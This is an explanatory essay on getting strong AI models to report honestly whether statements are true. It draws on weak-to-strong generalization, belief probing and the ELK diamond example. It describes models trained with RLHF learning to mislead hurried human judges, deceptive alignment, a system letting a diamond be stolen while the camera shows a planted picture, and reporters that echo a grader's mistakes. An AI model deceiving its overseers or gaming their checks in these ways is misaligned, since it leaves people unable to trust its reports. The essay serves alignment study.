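# Eliciting honesty from a strong AI model: getting it to tell us whether a statement is true

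## The proposal to ask a strong model whether a statement is true

Eliciting honesty is a proposed way to supervise AI models that know more than the people in charge of them. Developers would train a model to report whether any given statement in ordinary language is true, then rely on its reports about statements that no person can check. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. It appears in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a December 2023 paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. An appendix to the paper gives it one line in a short list of abilities worth drawing out of a model more capable than its makers. The proposal would work only if several assumptions about what models learn and how training changes them are true, and any one of these could be false even if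 the others are true.

### Language models, labels and activations

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It does this with a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of different strengths. These strengths are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, an algorithm runs the network over an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights whenever a prediction is off. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model.

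A base model is trained only to continue text. Given a question, it may produce a correct answer, a common mistake or more questions, since all of these follow questions in its training text.

Developers then train the base model further to make it useful. One way is supervised fine-tuning, which means more training on a smaller set of chosen examples. For the purpose at hand the examples would be statements, each with a label: 1 for true, 0 for false. The model reads a statement and gives a probability p that the label is 1. The training algorithm computes a penalty, usually the cross-entropy

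−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label, and shifts the weights to make the average penalty smaller. If the label is 1 and the model gives p = 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. If it gives p = 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The y in the formula is whatever the labeller wrote down, right or wrong.

The other common way is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare several responses to the same request and say which they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict their preferences and scores the original model's responses. Training then makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

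Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes activations as the long lists of numbers that a model turns words into before it produces words again. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations differ for every text. Researchers can fine-tune a model to state whether a sentence is true, or they can leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from its activations whether the sentence is true.

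### When people can no longer judge the answers

Supervised fine-tuning on human labels and RLHF both rely on people's judgements. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF is very effective as long as raters can tell good behaviour from bad. When raters can't, training still rewards whatever they approve of.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows this happening with small models and ordinary tasks. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. They paid people to judge the results, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training raised the share of programs that the judges approved by 14.3 percentage points, but barely raised the share that were correct. The share of wrong programs that the judges approved rose by 18.3 points. On the reading questions,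 where the reward model imitated human judgements of answers and arguments, the share of wrong answers that the judges approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The programs had become harder to read, and some of the faulty ones passed every test the judges wrote.

Wen and colleagues had too little human data to train a reward model for the programs, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. They chose two because judges in a pilot rarely tried more than two or three. People could have found all these errors given time, but the judges were in a hurry. Errors are harder to deal with when more time would not help much, or when nobody has enough of it.

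Burns and colleagues illustrated that case with a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. This was hypothetical in 2023, but *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a real example. Over eleven days, Anthropic's Claude models ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another. They wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and the resulting change added more than a million lines. Sumner asks how anyone reviews such a change. In this case, a test suite with a million assertions checked the code, and further copies of Claude saw only the changed code and were told to find reasons it was wrong. These copies caught real faults, including code that would have freed the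 same memory twice.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI-written code to overwhelm human reviewers long before any single piece is beyond an expert's understanding. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and they quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

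Suppose an AI model has written a program of this size, and somebody wants to know whether the statement "this program contains no backdoor" is true. A program with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a particular input, known to whoever planted the backdoor, that gives the sender control. Tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because they would have to include that input. Asking another copy of the model to review the code is more promising, but it helps only if that copy reports what it finds. The statement is either true or false, and the model may well be able to tell which. We will use this example from here on.

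*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) expresses the general difficulty mathematically. Let f be the function we want a model to compute, which here takes a program and returns "backdoor" or "no backdoor". If people cannot compute f themselves, it is unclear how they could train a model to compute it, or check afterwards that the model does.

### What Burns and colleagues proposed

The appendix starts from a larger plan, which Burns and colleagues took from two of their co-authors, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. In this plan, developers wait until they have a model that can do alignment research by itself. They align that model well enough to trust its work, test it with the best tools available, and then have it use a lot of computing power to work out how to align models far stronger than itself. The first model able to do this research would probably already surpass people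 in important ways, so ordinary human feedback would probably not be enough to align it.

This is where eliciting particular abilities comes in. Burns and colleagues name four, each in the form of a question:

- Safety: could something an AI system does seriously endanger people's lives or well-being?
- Honesty: "is a given natural language statement true or false?"
- Instruction following: has the system faithfully done what the user asked for?
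- Code security: does a piece of code have serious vulnerabilities or backdoors, and is it safe to run?

The backdoor example falls under code security as well as honesty. A model that could reliably tell us whether a statement is true would cover the whole list, since "this reply does what the user asked" and "this action endangers nobody" are statements too. This generality makes honesty the most valuable of the four, but it also means the method would have to work on very different kinds of statements.

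Burns and colleagues argue that people might be able to get such an ability out of a model even when they could not grade its answers, because they would not have to teach it anything. A model that can write complicated code should, intuitively, also be able to tell whether the code does what the user wanted. The weak supervisor, meaning the person or weaker model supplying the labels, then only has to get the strong model to apply knowledge it already has. This is what "eliciting" means, and it is why a supervisor who is often wrong might still be good enough. The paper's main experiments were meant to test whether that can happen, and strong models trained on a weaker model's labels usually did better than the weaker model.

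In a companion post, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike describes the procedure for truth. Developers train the strong model on questions that people can answer, even if less accurately than the model could, and rely on it to extend the concept of truth to questions that people cannot answer. In the backdoor example, developers might collect short programs that engineers can read from end to end, including some with backdoors the engineers planted, fine-tune the model to call each one clean or not, and then show it the million lines. The main alternative, scalable oversight, is to improve the human judgement itself, for instance by having models criticise one another's work in front of a human judge. Leike expects developers to combine the two.

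Burns and colleagues foresee two uses for this ability, at opposite extremes. In the ideal case, it would be robust enough to turn into a reward model. A code-writing model would produce programs, the honesty model would score each one by how probable it finds "this program contains no backdoor", and training would push the code-writing model towards higher scores. This is attractive because no human needs to look at the individual programs. It is also demanding, because training favours any program that scores highly, including one whose backdoor the honesty model overlooks. Burns and colleagues left the question of whether such optimisation can be safe to future work, and Leike's post says that the team had not yet studied how robust these models are to it.

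At the other extreme, people query the model by hand, as an "oracle". An engineer asks about the program, reads the answer and decides what to do. No other model trains on the answers, so nothing is searching for the oracle's mistakes. Burns and colleagues think that even an oracle that is not entirely robust might help people find a more robust solution. They add in a footnote that ideally one would elicit several related concepts and check whether the answers agree. For example, if the model labels "this program contains no backdoor" as true but reports a backdoor when asked to review the code's security, at least one answer is wrong.

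### The assumptions and the argument

The appendix also lists assumptions behind the plan, which Burns and colleagues say they do not take to be valid by default. Three of them are more about how events will unfold than about the method. One is that people will have enough time to use somewhat superhuman models before vastly stronger ones arrive. Another is that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, with a gap between supervisor and model of perhaps four orders of magnitude in effective computing power. The third is that nobody has to settle the hard philosophical questions about human values first.

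The other three bear directly on honesty. One is that the strong model has a concept such as honesty that is natural enough to it for people to elicit, and that extends to new cases in ways people would endorse if they understood everything the model understands. Another is that the elicited concept is robust to optimisation, or that alignment needs only a little optimisation against it. The last is about deception and comes up below.

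Put together with the reasoning about elicitation, these yield an argument in five premises.

1. The model holds a view on the statement. It has worked out whether the program contains a backdoor, or it would do so if asked.
2. Truth is a concept the model already uses. "This program contains no backdoor", if true, has something in common inside the model with true statements about chemistry or geography, so training does not have to build the concept from nothing.
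3. Something people can supply picks that concept out. It might be a set of labelled statements, or a rule such as that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Whatever it is, it has to single out truth from the other things the model could report that would fit equally well.
4. What it picks out carries over to statements that people cannot check. The model that learned on short programs applies the same standard to the million lines. Leike calls relying on this a "leap of faith on generalization".
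5. The result withstands the optimisation that people apply to it, or they apply little. A reward model needs the first half of this premise, while an oracle can make do with the second.

If all five hold, the engineer can ask about the backdoor and act on the answer.

The proposal also relies on an assumption about deception. Burns and colleagues suppose that a base model, however intelligent, will not be much of an agent. They expect it to have no long-term goals of its own, so it would not be "deceptively aligned", meaning that it would not behave well in training as a means to some other end. They would first elicit abilities from this capable but safe model and only then build something that acts in the world. The order matters because a model with its own aims could answer correctly where people can check and lie where they can't. Leike writes that we should expect a superhuman model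 to understand when people are taking the leap of faith, which makes that a particularly natural moment for the model to turn on them.

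## Truth, honesty and what counts as a model's belief

An engineer can rely on a model's answer about the backdoor only if the model has a belief about it and its answer matches that belief. We judge belief and honesty in other people all the time without defining them. It is much less clear what those words would mean for a neural network, and some reasonable definitions have awkward results.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

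Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the terms with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows the variables that matter in a situation, with arrows for which of them influence which, and includes probabilities. They use one diagram, M*, to describe the world as it is, and another, Mᴬ, to describe the world as the agent takes it to be. An "agent" here is any AI system that answers questions. Each question is about the value of some variable Y, and the agent answers with a value y.

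The answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if no other value is more probable under the agent's own model, given what the agent has observed:

Prᴬ(Y = y | o) ≥ Prᴬ(Y = y′ | o) for every value y′ that Y could take,

where Prᴬ stands for probabilities under Mᴬ and o for the agent's observations. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are, in every situation it might face, and the same goes for truthful. The facts settle whether an answer is truthful. Whether it is honest depends only on the agent's picture of the facts.

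Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who has to decide whether a player is offside and relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. Suppose offside and onside seem equally likely until a linesman flags. After the flag, the probability of offside is 0.99, so "offside" is the honest call. About one such call in a hundred will be false, but no other referee with the same information could have done better.

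They then imagine a referee who ignores the linesmen because he thinks they have taken bribes. In fact, these linesmen are never wrong. A player scores from an onside position, the linesmen report it correctly, and the referee disallows the goal. This call is honest too, since the referee believes the linesmen were bribed. But here the information was available, and the referee didn't use it because his model of the world was mistaken.

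A model that overlooks a backdoor and reports "this program contains no backdoor" is still being honest. Eliciting honesty can give us the model's conclusions, including mistaken ones.

### When honest answers are also true

We want to know when a model's best guess is good enough to act on. Theorem 4.1 in Friedl and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

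One condition is that the agent has enough information. Its observations must single out one value of Y as the most likely, and that value must almost always be correct. This is provably equivalent to requiring M* to give one value probability 1, given the observations, so relying on a linesman who is right 99% of the time isn't enough.

The other condition is that the agent is capable enough, as measured by its regret, which is the expected reward it loses by not following the best possible policy. The proof builds on a theorem by Richens and Everitt that an agent with low regret across a wide range of changed circumstances must have learned an approximately correct model of its environment. If the regret is at most δ, the agent's probabilities are off by at most Cδ, for some constant C that depends on the environment. Given enough information, M* assigns the correct value probability 1,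 so the agent assigns it at least 1 − Cδ and assigns every wrong value at most Cδ. If Cδ is below ½, the correct value is the agent's best guess, so an agent that reports its best guess reports the truth.

The theorem covers almost all environments of a simple type, in which the agent makes a single decision, the best decision depends on the state of the world, and the decision affects the agent's reward only directly. Friedl and colleagues also assume, less visibly, that every agent makes optimal use of its model of the world, and this assumption matters more for the backdoor. The code determines whether some hidden input gives an outsider control of the program, and the model has all of the code, so the information condition seems to hold. But the assumption sets aside the difficulty of working out the answer. A real model reading a million lines has limited computing power and may not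 finish, much as a chess player who knows all the rules can miss a mate in six.

Still, the theorem gives developers a reason to train on correct labels. They cannot observe Mᴬ, so they cannot reward honesty directly, but they can reward true answers wherever they know the truth. This works even for agents that don't meet the theorem's conditions. For example, if an infallible video review scores every call, a referee who trusts the linesmen does best by reporting whatever seems most likely. Friedl and colleagues also prove that correct feedback during training cannot guarantee honesty afterwards, which the next section covers.

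### What would count as a belief

All of this assumes that the agent has something like Mᴬ. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what we would have to find inside a language model before it made sense to say it has beliefs. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning something in the activations that the model uses to mark a sentence as true or false and to work out what to write. They set four requirements, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

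To meet the *accuracy* criterion, the representation should mostly be right about statements where we know the answer and expect the model to know it too, such as "Paris is the capital of France". If a model has beliefs worth talking about, the true ones should help explain why it performs well. But the statements available for this test are all well settled, so it can't distinguish "true" from "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by scientists". Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier re-examined some probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so those probes had not found a representation of truth.

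*Coherence.* If the representation gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.97, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.03, and rewording a sentence should not change its probability. The probabilities should also be consistent for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". We can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The same check would work for statements about the backdoor. Coherence alone proves little, because the statements that are true in some imaginary world are also coherent.

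*Uniformity* means that the same way of reading the representation should work across subjects. Suppose true statements about cities sit at one end of a line in activation space and true statements about plants sit at the other. Someone who learned to read the line from cities would label true statements about plants as false and false ones as true. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model could represent truth differently for each subject and still have beliefs in some sense. But we couldn't then find the model's belief about the backdoor by studying its beliefs about geography.

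The *use* requirement is that the representation affects what the model does in the way a belief would. In their example, someone asks the model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. Researchers then edit the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" moves towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. For the backdoor, they could push "this program contains a backdoor" towards false and see whether the model becomes willing to recommend installing the program. This requirement is hard to test in general, because what a model does with a belief also depends on what else is driving its behaviour, and it can use a true belief to deceive people as well as to inform them.

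Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four requirements to language models. Large models did well on accuracy, and their behaviour changed reliably when their activations were shifted along the directions the probes had found. Training the probes on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate, which is unfortunate because it is the one requirement people could check on the backdoor statement itself without already knowing the answer.

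### Finding beliefs in behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside language models because they thought the models' behaviour provided too little evidence of their beliefs. Economists measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but a language model has no use for the money. Two years later, Smolin and Wilder made considerable progress using behaviour alone in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026).

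They started from a view held by some philosophers, that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has that belief. The view needs some discipline. As Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out, we can make sense of any behaviour whatever if we are free to attribute beliefs that are odd enough. So Smolin and Wilder allowed the model a single number z for each case, between 0 and 1, and required its actions to depend on z in a simple way. For a yes-or-no decision the rule was

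logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)). The constants α and β can vary from one kind of question to another but not from case to case. The higher the degree of belief, the likelier the yes.

Smolin and Wilder gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average. They asked sixteen questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision given a stated threshold, a decision given stated penalties for errors, or a bet. They inferred the hidden number z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs in the right order, compared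 with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

For the best models, one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. So the probability a capable model gives on questions like these is closely related to how it will act, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to simply ask. But this result doesn't establish what z is about. A model that based every answer on what a good doctor would think of the patient would also be consistent across sixteen questions, and would pass.

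Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief about a case depends partly on the reasoning it has just written. They had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability many times after each passage. About half the variation in the responses to a given case depended on which passage came before. So two copies of one model could read the same million lines, reach opposite conclusions about the backdoor, and both be honest.

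### Whether there is any belief to find

Some people think it is misguided to look for beliefs in a language model. Murray Shanahan, whom Herrmann and Levinstein quote, argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what training selects for with how the trained system achieves it. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people ended up able to track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A system trained only to predict text might track the truth for the same reason. This reply seems right to me, though it only shows that such a system could have beliefs.

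The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued from considerations of rationality that language models do not think. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) reject this argument but suggest that if these models think at all, they probably do so only by association. A purely associative model might pass from suspicious-looking code to the word "backdoor" without inferring anything, and we would have less reason to expect its answers to be consistent with one another. In an earlier post, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*, Levinstein and Herrmann cautioned that language models write as people do but are structured so differently that similar output is poor evidence of similar inner workings.

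By contrast, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing beliefs to any model that has states that play the role of beliefs. A model could have beliefs in this minimal sense without having experiences or the rest of a human mind.

The proposal needs only the lean sense of belief, since an engineer asking about the backdoor doesn't care whether the model has an inner life. The doubt that matters is whether the model has any settled state about this particular statement. It might say "no backdoor" under one wording and "backdoor" under another, with nothing inside it to make either answer its real opinion. Asking for an honest answer would then be like asking someone for their true preference on a question they have never thought about. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may turn out to have no representation that meets their requirements, and they think talk of beliefs would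 not be much help in that case.

### Burns's argument that a text predictor would represent truth

Even if today's models have beliefs about kidney patients, a strong model might have none about statements beyond human knowledge. In 2022 Collin Burns, the first author of the OpenAI paper, argued that it would have such beliefs. He considered a future base model far more knowledgeable than people.

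His claim 1 is about what such a model would write. Suppose somebody could prompt the model with a list of very hard questions that it knows the answers to and no person does, each followed by its correct answer, and then add a new question of the same difficulty. The text so far suggests a writer who gets such questions right, so the best prediction is another right answer. In our example, the prompt would contain many enormous programs, each with a correct verdict on whether it has a backdoor, followed by a new program.

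Burns's claim 2 is about the model's internal representations. If claim 1 holds, the model needs to represent whether the statements it reads are true, because this helps it infer what the writer is like and so predict what comes next. Burns compared truth to sentiment. After reading the first half of a film review, a model predicts the second half better if it represents whether the reviewer liked the film.

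A small experiment supports the mechanism behind claim 2. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false statements with other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period, its activations came to separate true statements from false ones along a straight line, which improved its predictions. They found a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models. The evidence covers only facts in the training data, whereas Burns's argument concerns facts that no human writer knows.

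Burns saw this gap. People write the text that base models learn from, so to predict it a model mostly needs to represent what people would say is true, and he guessed that the models of 2022 represented nothing beyond that. He had ideas for distinguishing what is true from what people would say is true, which belong with the search for truth without labels. He also worried that a model's superhuman knowledge might never connect to language. MuZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level, presumably has concepts that no player has, but no English sentence activates them. A strong model might likewise understand a program deeply without ever computing whether the sentence "this program contains no backdoor" is true. Burns was about 75 to 80% confident, mostly because he thought that if a model did not represent truth in this way by default, a suitable prompt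 or a small change to its training would make it do so.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2021 report that set out the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, accepted claim 1. He also accepted claim 2 on a suitable reading of "represent", but the two disagreed about how to read that word. In a loose sense, a model represents anything that some procedure, however long, could work out from its activations. Christiano replied that what matters is how simple it is to decode the truth compared with the alternative, "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss". During training, that alternative might amount to predicting what the labeller will write.

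If truth is a single direction in the activations, a weighted sum of a few thousand numbers is enough to read it, and reporting the truth is far simpler than modelling a labeller. But if the model's understanding of the program is spread over thousands of partial results, and reaching a verdict on the backdoor takes a long further calculation, honesty may not be the simpler policy. Christiano thought it more likely than not that truth would be simple enough, at least for some way past human level, but he did not find Burns's argument for this very convincing. Of Burns's worries, the missing connection to language concerned him most, especially for models whose training no longer ties what they know to what people have written.

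I think Christiano has identified the right question. Claims 1 and 2 make it plausible that the information is somewhere in the model, but they don't imply that it is easy to get out.

### Hard cases for the definitions

Friedl and colleagues' definition works for a clear question with a clear best guess, but many of the statements we would want to ask about are unclear or have no clear best guess.

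Suppose the model gives "this program contains no backdoor" a probability of 0.6. The honest answer is then "true", just as it would be at 0.999, but the engineer needs to know which probability the model gives. If missing a backdoor would be nineteen times as bad as investigating unnecessarily, the engineer should investigate whenever the probability of a backdoor is above 1/(19 + 1), or 5%. Here that probability is 40%, so the honest "true" would badly mislead the engineer.

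Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that an uncertain agent could interpret the question differently, for instance as a request for its probability, and that honesty would then need a different definition. They chose to treat the question as a request for a best guess because language models mostly make plain assertions. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more demanding usage, in which an honest model must express its knowledge faithfully, recognise what it doesn't know and convey its uncertainty. A model that gives a statement a probability of 0.6 and answers only "true" doesn't meet this standard.

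Asking the model for the probability suits our purposes better. The cross-entropy penalty already fits this approach, because if the model's own probability that the label is 1 is q, its expected penalty is lowest when it reports exactly q. People can then check whether the model is calibrated: for example, about 80% of the statements to which it gives 80% should be true. They can only check this on statements whose truth they can find out.

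Vague statements cause a different problem, which is that the model may know every relevant fact and still have no definite answer. Suppose the program contains a maintenance password that its developers added for customer support and then forgot. Whether that is a backdoor depends on how precisely the word is defined. A probability of 0.5 would be misleading, since it would suggest that the model is unsure about the program. A narrower question avoids this, such as whether any input lets a person without an account take control.

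A value judgement may have no fact for Y to stand for. "This design is elegant" has no agreed value in M*, and without one "truthful" has no meaning. The benchmarks that Li and colleagues survey tend to class such questions as "unknown". SelfAware, for example, includes "completely subjective" and "philosophical" questions, and rewards a model for admitting that it doesn't know. But "I don't know" is a strange reply to a question about elegance, because it implies that further research might settle the question. We could instead ask whether most experienced engineers would call the design elegant, which does have a factual answer. That question, however, asks for a prediction of human opinion, which the proposal was meant to get beyond. This limitation matters because statements like "this action endangers nobody", which were part of the appeal of honesty, mix fact with judgement about which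 risks count.

Friedl and colleagues explicitly assume away a harder case, ontology mismatch, in which the model does not think in our concepts. Their definitions require M* and Mᴬ to contain the same variables. Suppose an eighteenth-century chemist asks a modern one whether the air in a jar is full of phlogiston, the substance that burning things were supposed to give off. The modern chemist has no such variable. She can translate part of the question and say that a candle will go out in the jar because the oxygen has gone. But if he asks how much the phlogiston weighs, she can't answer honestly in his terms. A strong model might have the same difficulty with our questions. For example, it might follow how information moves through a program using categories we lack, none of which matches "backdoor". Friedl and colleagues suggest that even defining the problem may be difficult for models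 whose concepts are very different from ours.

Finally, a model may be playing a character. If it speaks as Aristotle and asserts that the Sun goes round the Earth, the answer fits Aristotle's beliefs but conflicts with the model's own. Models can distinguish someone else's beliefs from their own. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, report that when capable models read that Anna thinks a red cup is blue, they answer "blue" about Anna's belief and "red" about the cup. It is less clear that models still make this distinction when they are playing the character themselves.

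Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with historical figures, using false statements that each figure would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through an invisible aether. They used probes to place each statement on a scale from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 300 examples of a character's conversation made it play the part convincingly, but moved the false statements up the scale by only 0.05. A more thorough form of character training moved them up by 0.12. When challenged, the model stood by the character's false beliefs 62% of the time after the more thorough training, compared with 14% after the lighter fine-tuning.

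Sturgeon and colleagues caution that such probes may track something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. But if the probe results mean roughly what they seem to, a model can defend a claim stubbornly while its internal representation of truth changes only a little. Anyone who asks the model about the backdoor would then need to know whether it is giving its own view or that of a character it is playing. If training has taught it to play a competent human reviewer, it will give the reviewer's opinion of the program, even when the model itself has found something the reviewer would miss.

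## Why correct training answers do not settle what the model learns to report

A model can end up giving a reviewer's opinion of a program even if nobody meant it to play a reviewer and every label in its training was correct. Labels come from a grader, which may be a person, a test suite or another model. As long as the grader is right, "what is true" and "what the grader will say" fit the labels equally well. This is the main difficulty for the third premise, that people can supply something that distinguishes truth from the other things a model could report.

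### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system runs a building that protects a diamond from thieves. The building's machinery is too complicated for its owner to operate, and the owner watches the diamond through a camera.

The core of the system is a neural network called the predictor. It takes in what the camera has shown so far and a sequence of actions the building could take, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system runs many possible sequences through the predictor. Another model, trained on people's judgements, scores each predicted video by how good it would look to a person, and the system carries out the sequence whose video scores highest.

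This works as long as the camera shows what is happening in the room. But one of the sequences might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video would still show the diamond, so the search may well choose that sequence. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to lose the diamond, because it searches for whatever looks good on camera. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on people adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

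However, to predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, the predictor has to take into account the picture in front of the lens, so that information is somewhere in its activations. The owner therefore adds a reporter, another part of the network that takes in the predictor's internal computations and a question such as "Is the diamond in the room?" and answers it. People cannot train the reporter on cases they don't understand, so they train it on easy cases, where a weaker system ran the building and any tampering was obvious, and hope that it will answer the hard ones honestly too. Leike's procedure for the backdoor is the same, with short programs as the easy cases and the million lines as the hard one.

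Christiano and colleagues describe how this could fail. They suppose that the predictor's knowledge and the owner's knowledge each take the form of a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. The two nets have different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the owner has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". Two very different reporters would answer every easy question correctly.

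The *direct translator* finds the points where the predictor has placed the diamond, checks whether they lie in the vault or in the robber's pack, and reports the result.

The *human simulator* uses only the video and the actions. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and reports that conclusion.

If a picture of the diamond is in front of the camera lens, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If asked whether the million lines of code contain a backdoor, a human simulator would report "no backdoor" whenever an engineer would fail to find one, even if the rest of the model had identified the exact input that opens it.

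### A thousand statements

Suppose developers correctly label 1,000 statements about short programs, and the strong model has worked out whether each one is true. Both reporters answer all 1,000 correctly. The developers then ask about 200 statements on harder programs, 80 of which the grader would misjudge. The direct translator gets all 200 right. The human simulator gets 120 right and repeats the grader's mistakes on the other 80. The reporters' answers differ only on those 80 statements, and the grader would judge the simulator correct on every one.

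Suppose the grader also made 20 predictable mistakes in the training labels, for instance by always passing programs that hide a backdoor in a certain kind of arithmetic. The simulator reproduces the mistakes, and the translator loses 20 points because its correct answers don't match the labels.

| | Training score, all labels correct | Training score, 20 predictable mistakes | Correct answers on 200 harder statements |
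|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 1,000 | 980 | 200 |
| Human simulator | 1,000 | 1,000 | 120 |

The developers can see the training scores but not the last column. With perfect labels the scores are tied. With the 20 mistakes, training favours the simulator. In terms of the cross-entropy penalty, the simulator can predict every label with near certainty, so its average penalty is close to 0. The translator agrees with 98% of the labels, so it does best by giving its answers a probability of 0.98, and its average penalty is then

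−[0.98 log 0.98 + 0.02 log 0.02] ≈ 0.098.

*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, points out that a single wrong label is enough to break the tie between the two reporters. But the simulator has to be able to predict the mistake. If the grader had made 20 random errors, the simulator could not have predicted them, and both reporters would score 980.

How much a few predictable mistakes matter depends on whether something else in training favors the translator. Suppose training chooses the reporter with the shortest total description, meaning the bits needed to describe the reporter plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the labels. Correcting the translator takes about 141 bits for 1,000 labels, which is the penalty above converted to bits and multiplied by 1,000. The translator is therefore still chosen if the simulator takes at least 142 more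 bits to describe. With a million labels and the same error rate, the simulator could take about 141,000 more bits to describe and still be chosen. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, but the example suggests that collecting more labels with the same flaw favors the simulator further.

Christiano and colleagues were fairly relaxed about wrong labels. They worried more that even perfect labels do not by themselves favour the translator. They expected any method that solved that problem to tolerate a few errors too, and they had ideas for keeping errors rare. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better. They could also train a second model to point out how a label might be mistaken, or recheck the few labels that most affect what the reporter does in confusing cases.

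### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues stated and proved both halves of this example as theorems, using the definitions of honesty described earlier. They call the grader an evaluator. Because the evaluator need not be human, they call the human simulator an evaluation simulator. The evaluator's verdict is a variable E, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches E and 0 otherwise. An agent is robustly capable if, in every set of circumstances (or "distribution") it might face, it follows the policy that earns the most reward.

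Theorem 5.1 is about an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes during training. This means that on some training distribution there is a question about a variable Y for which

argmax_y Pr(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y Pr(Y = y | o),

where o stands for what the agent observes. In words, the agent's best prediction of the verdict would differ from its best guess at the truth. The theorem's conclusion is that every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, and is an evaluation simulator. The proof is short. Matching the verdict earns the most reward, so a capable agent gives the verdict as its answer, although it believes something else.

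That last step, about what the agent believes, relies on the earlier theorem about when honest answers are also true, so Theorem 5.1 has the same conditions. The agent's observations must determine the value of Y, and the result covers almost all environments of the same simple type. The capable agent need not always be dishonest. In our example, it would give its own best guess on 980 training statements and contradict it on 20, which is enough to count as dishonest.

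Theorem 5.2 is about perfect labels. It has four conditions:

- The training reward follows the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions.
- It does make mistakes on at least one distribution that training leaves out.
- The training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. For all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

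Under these conditions, the method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. This theorem holds without the restrictions on the type of environment.

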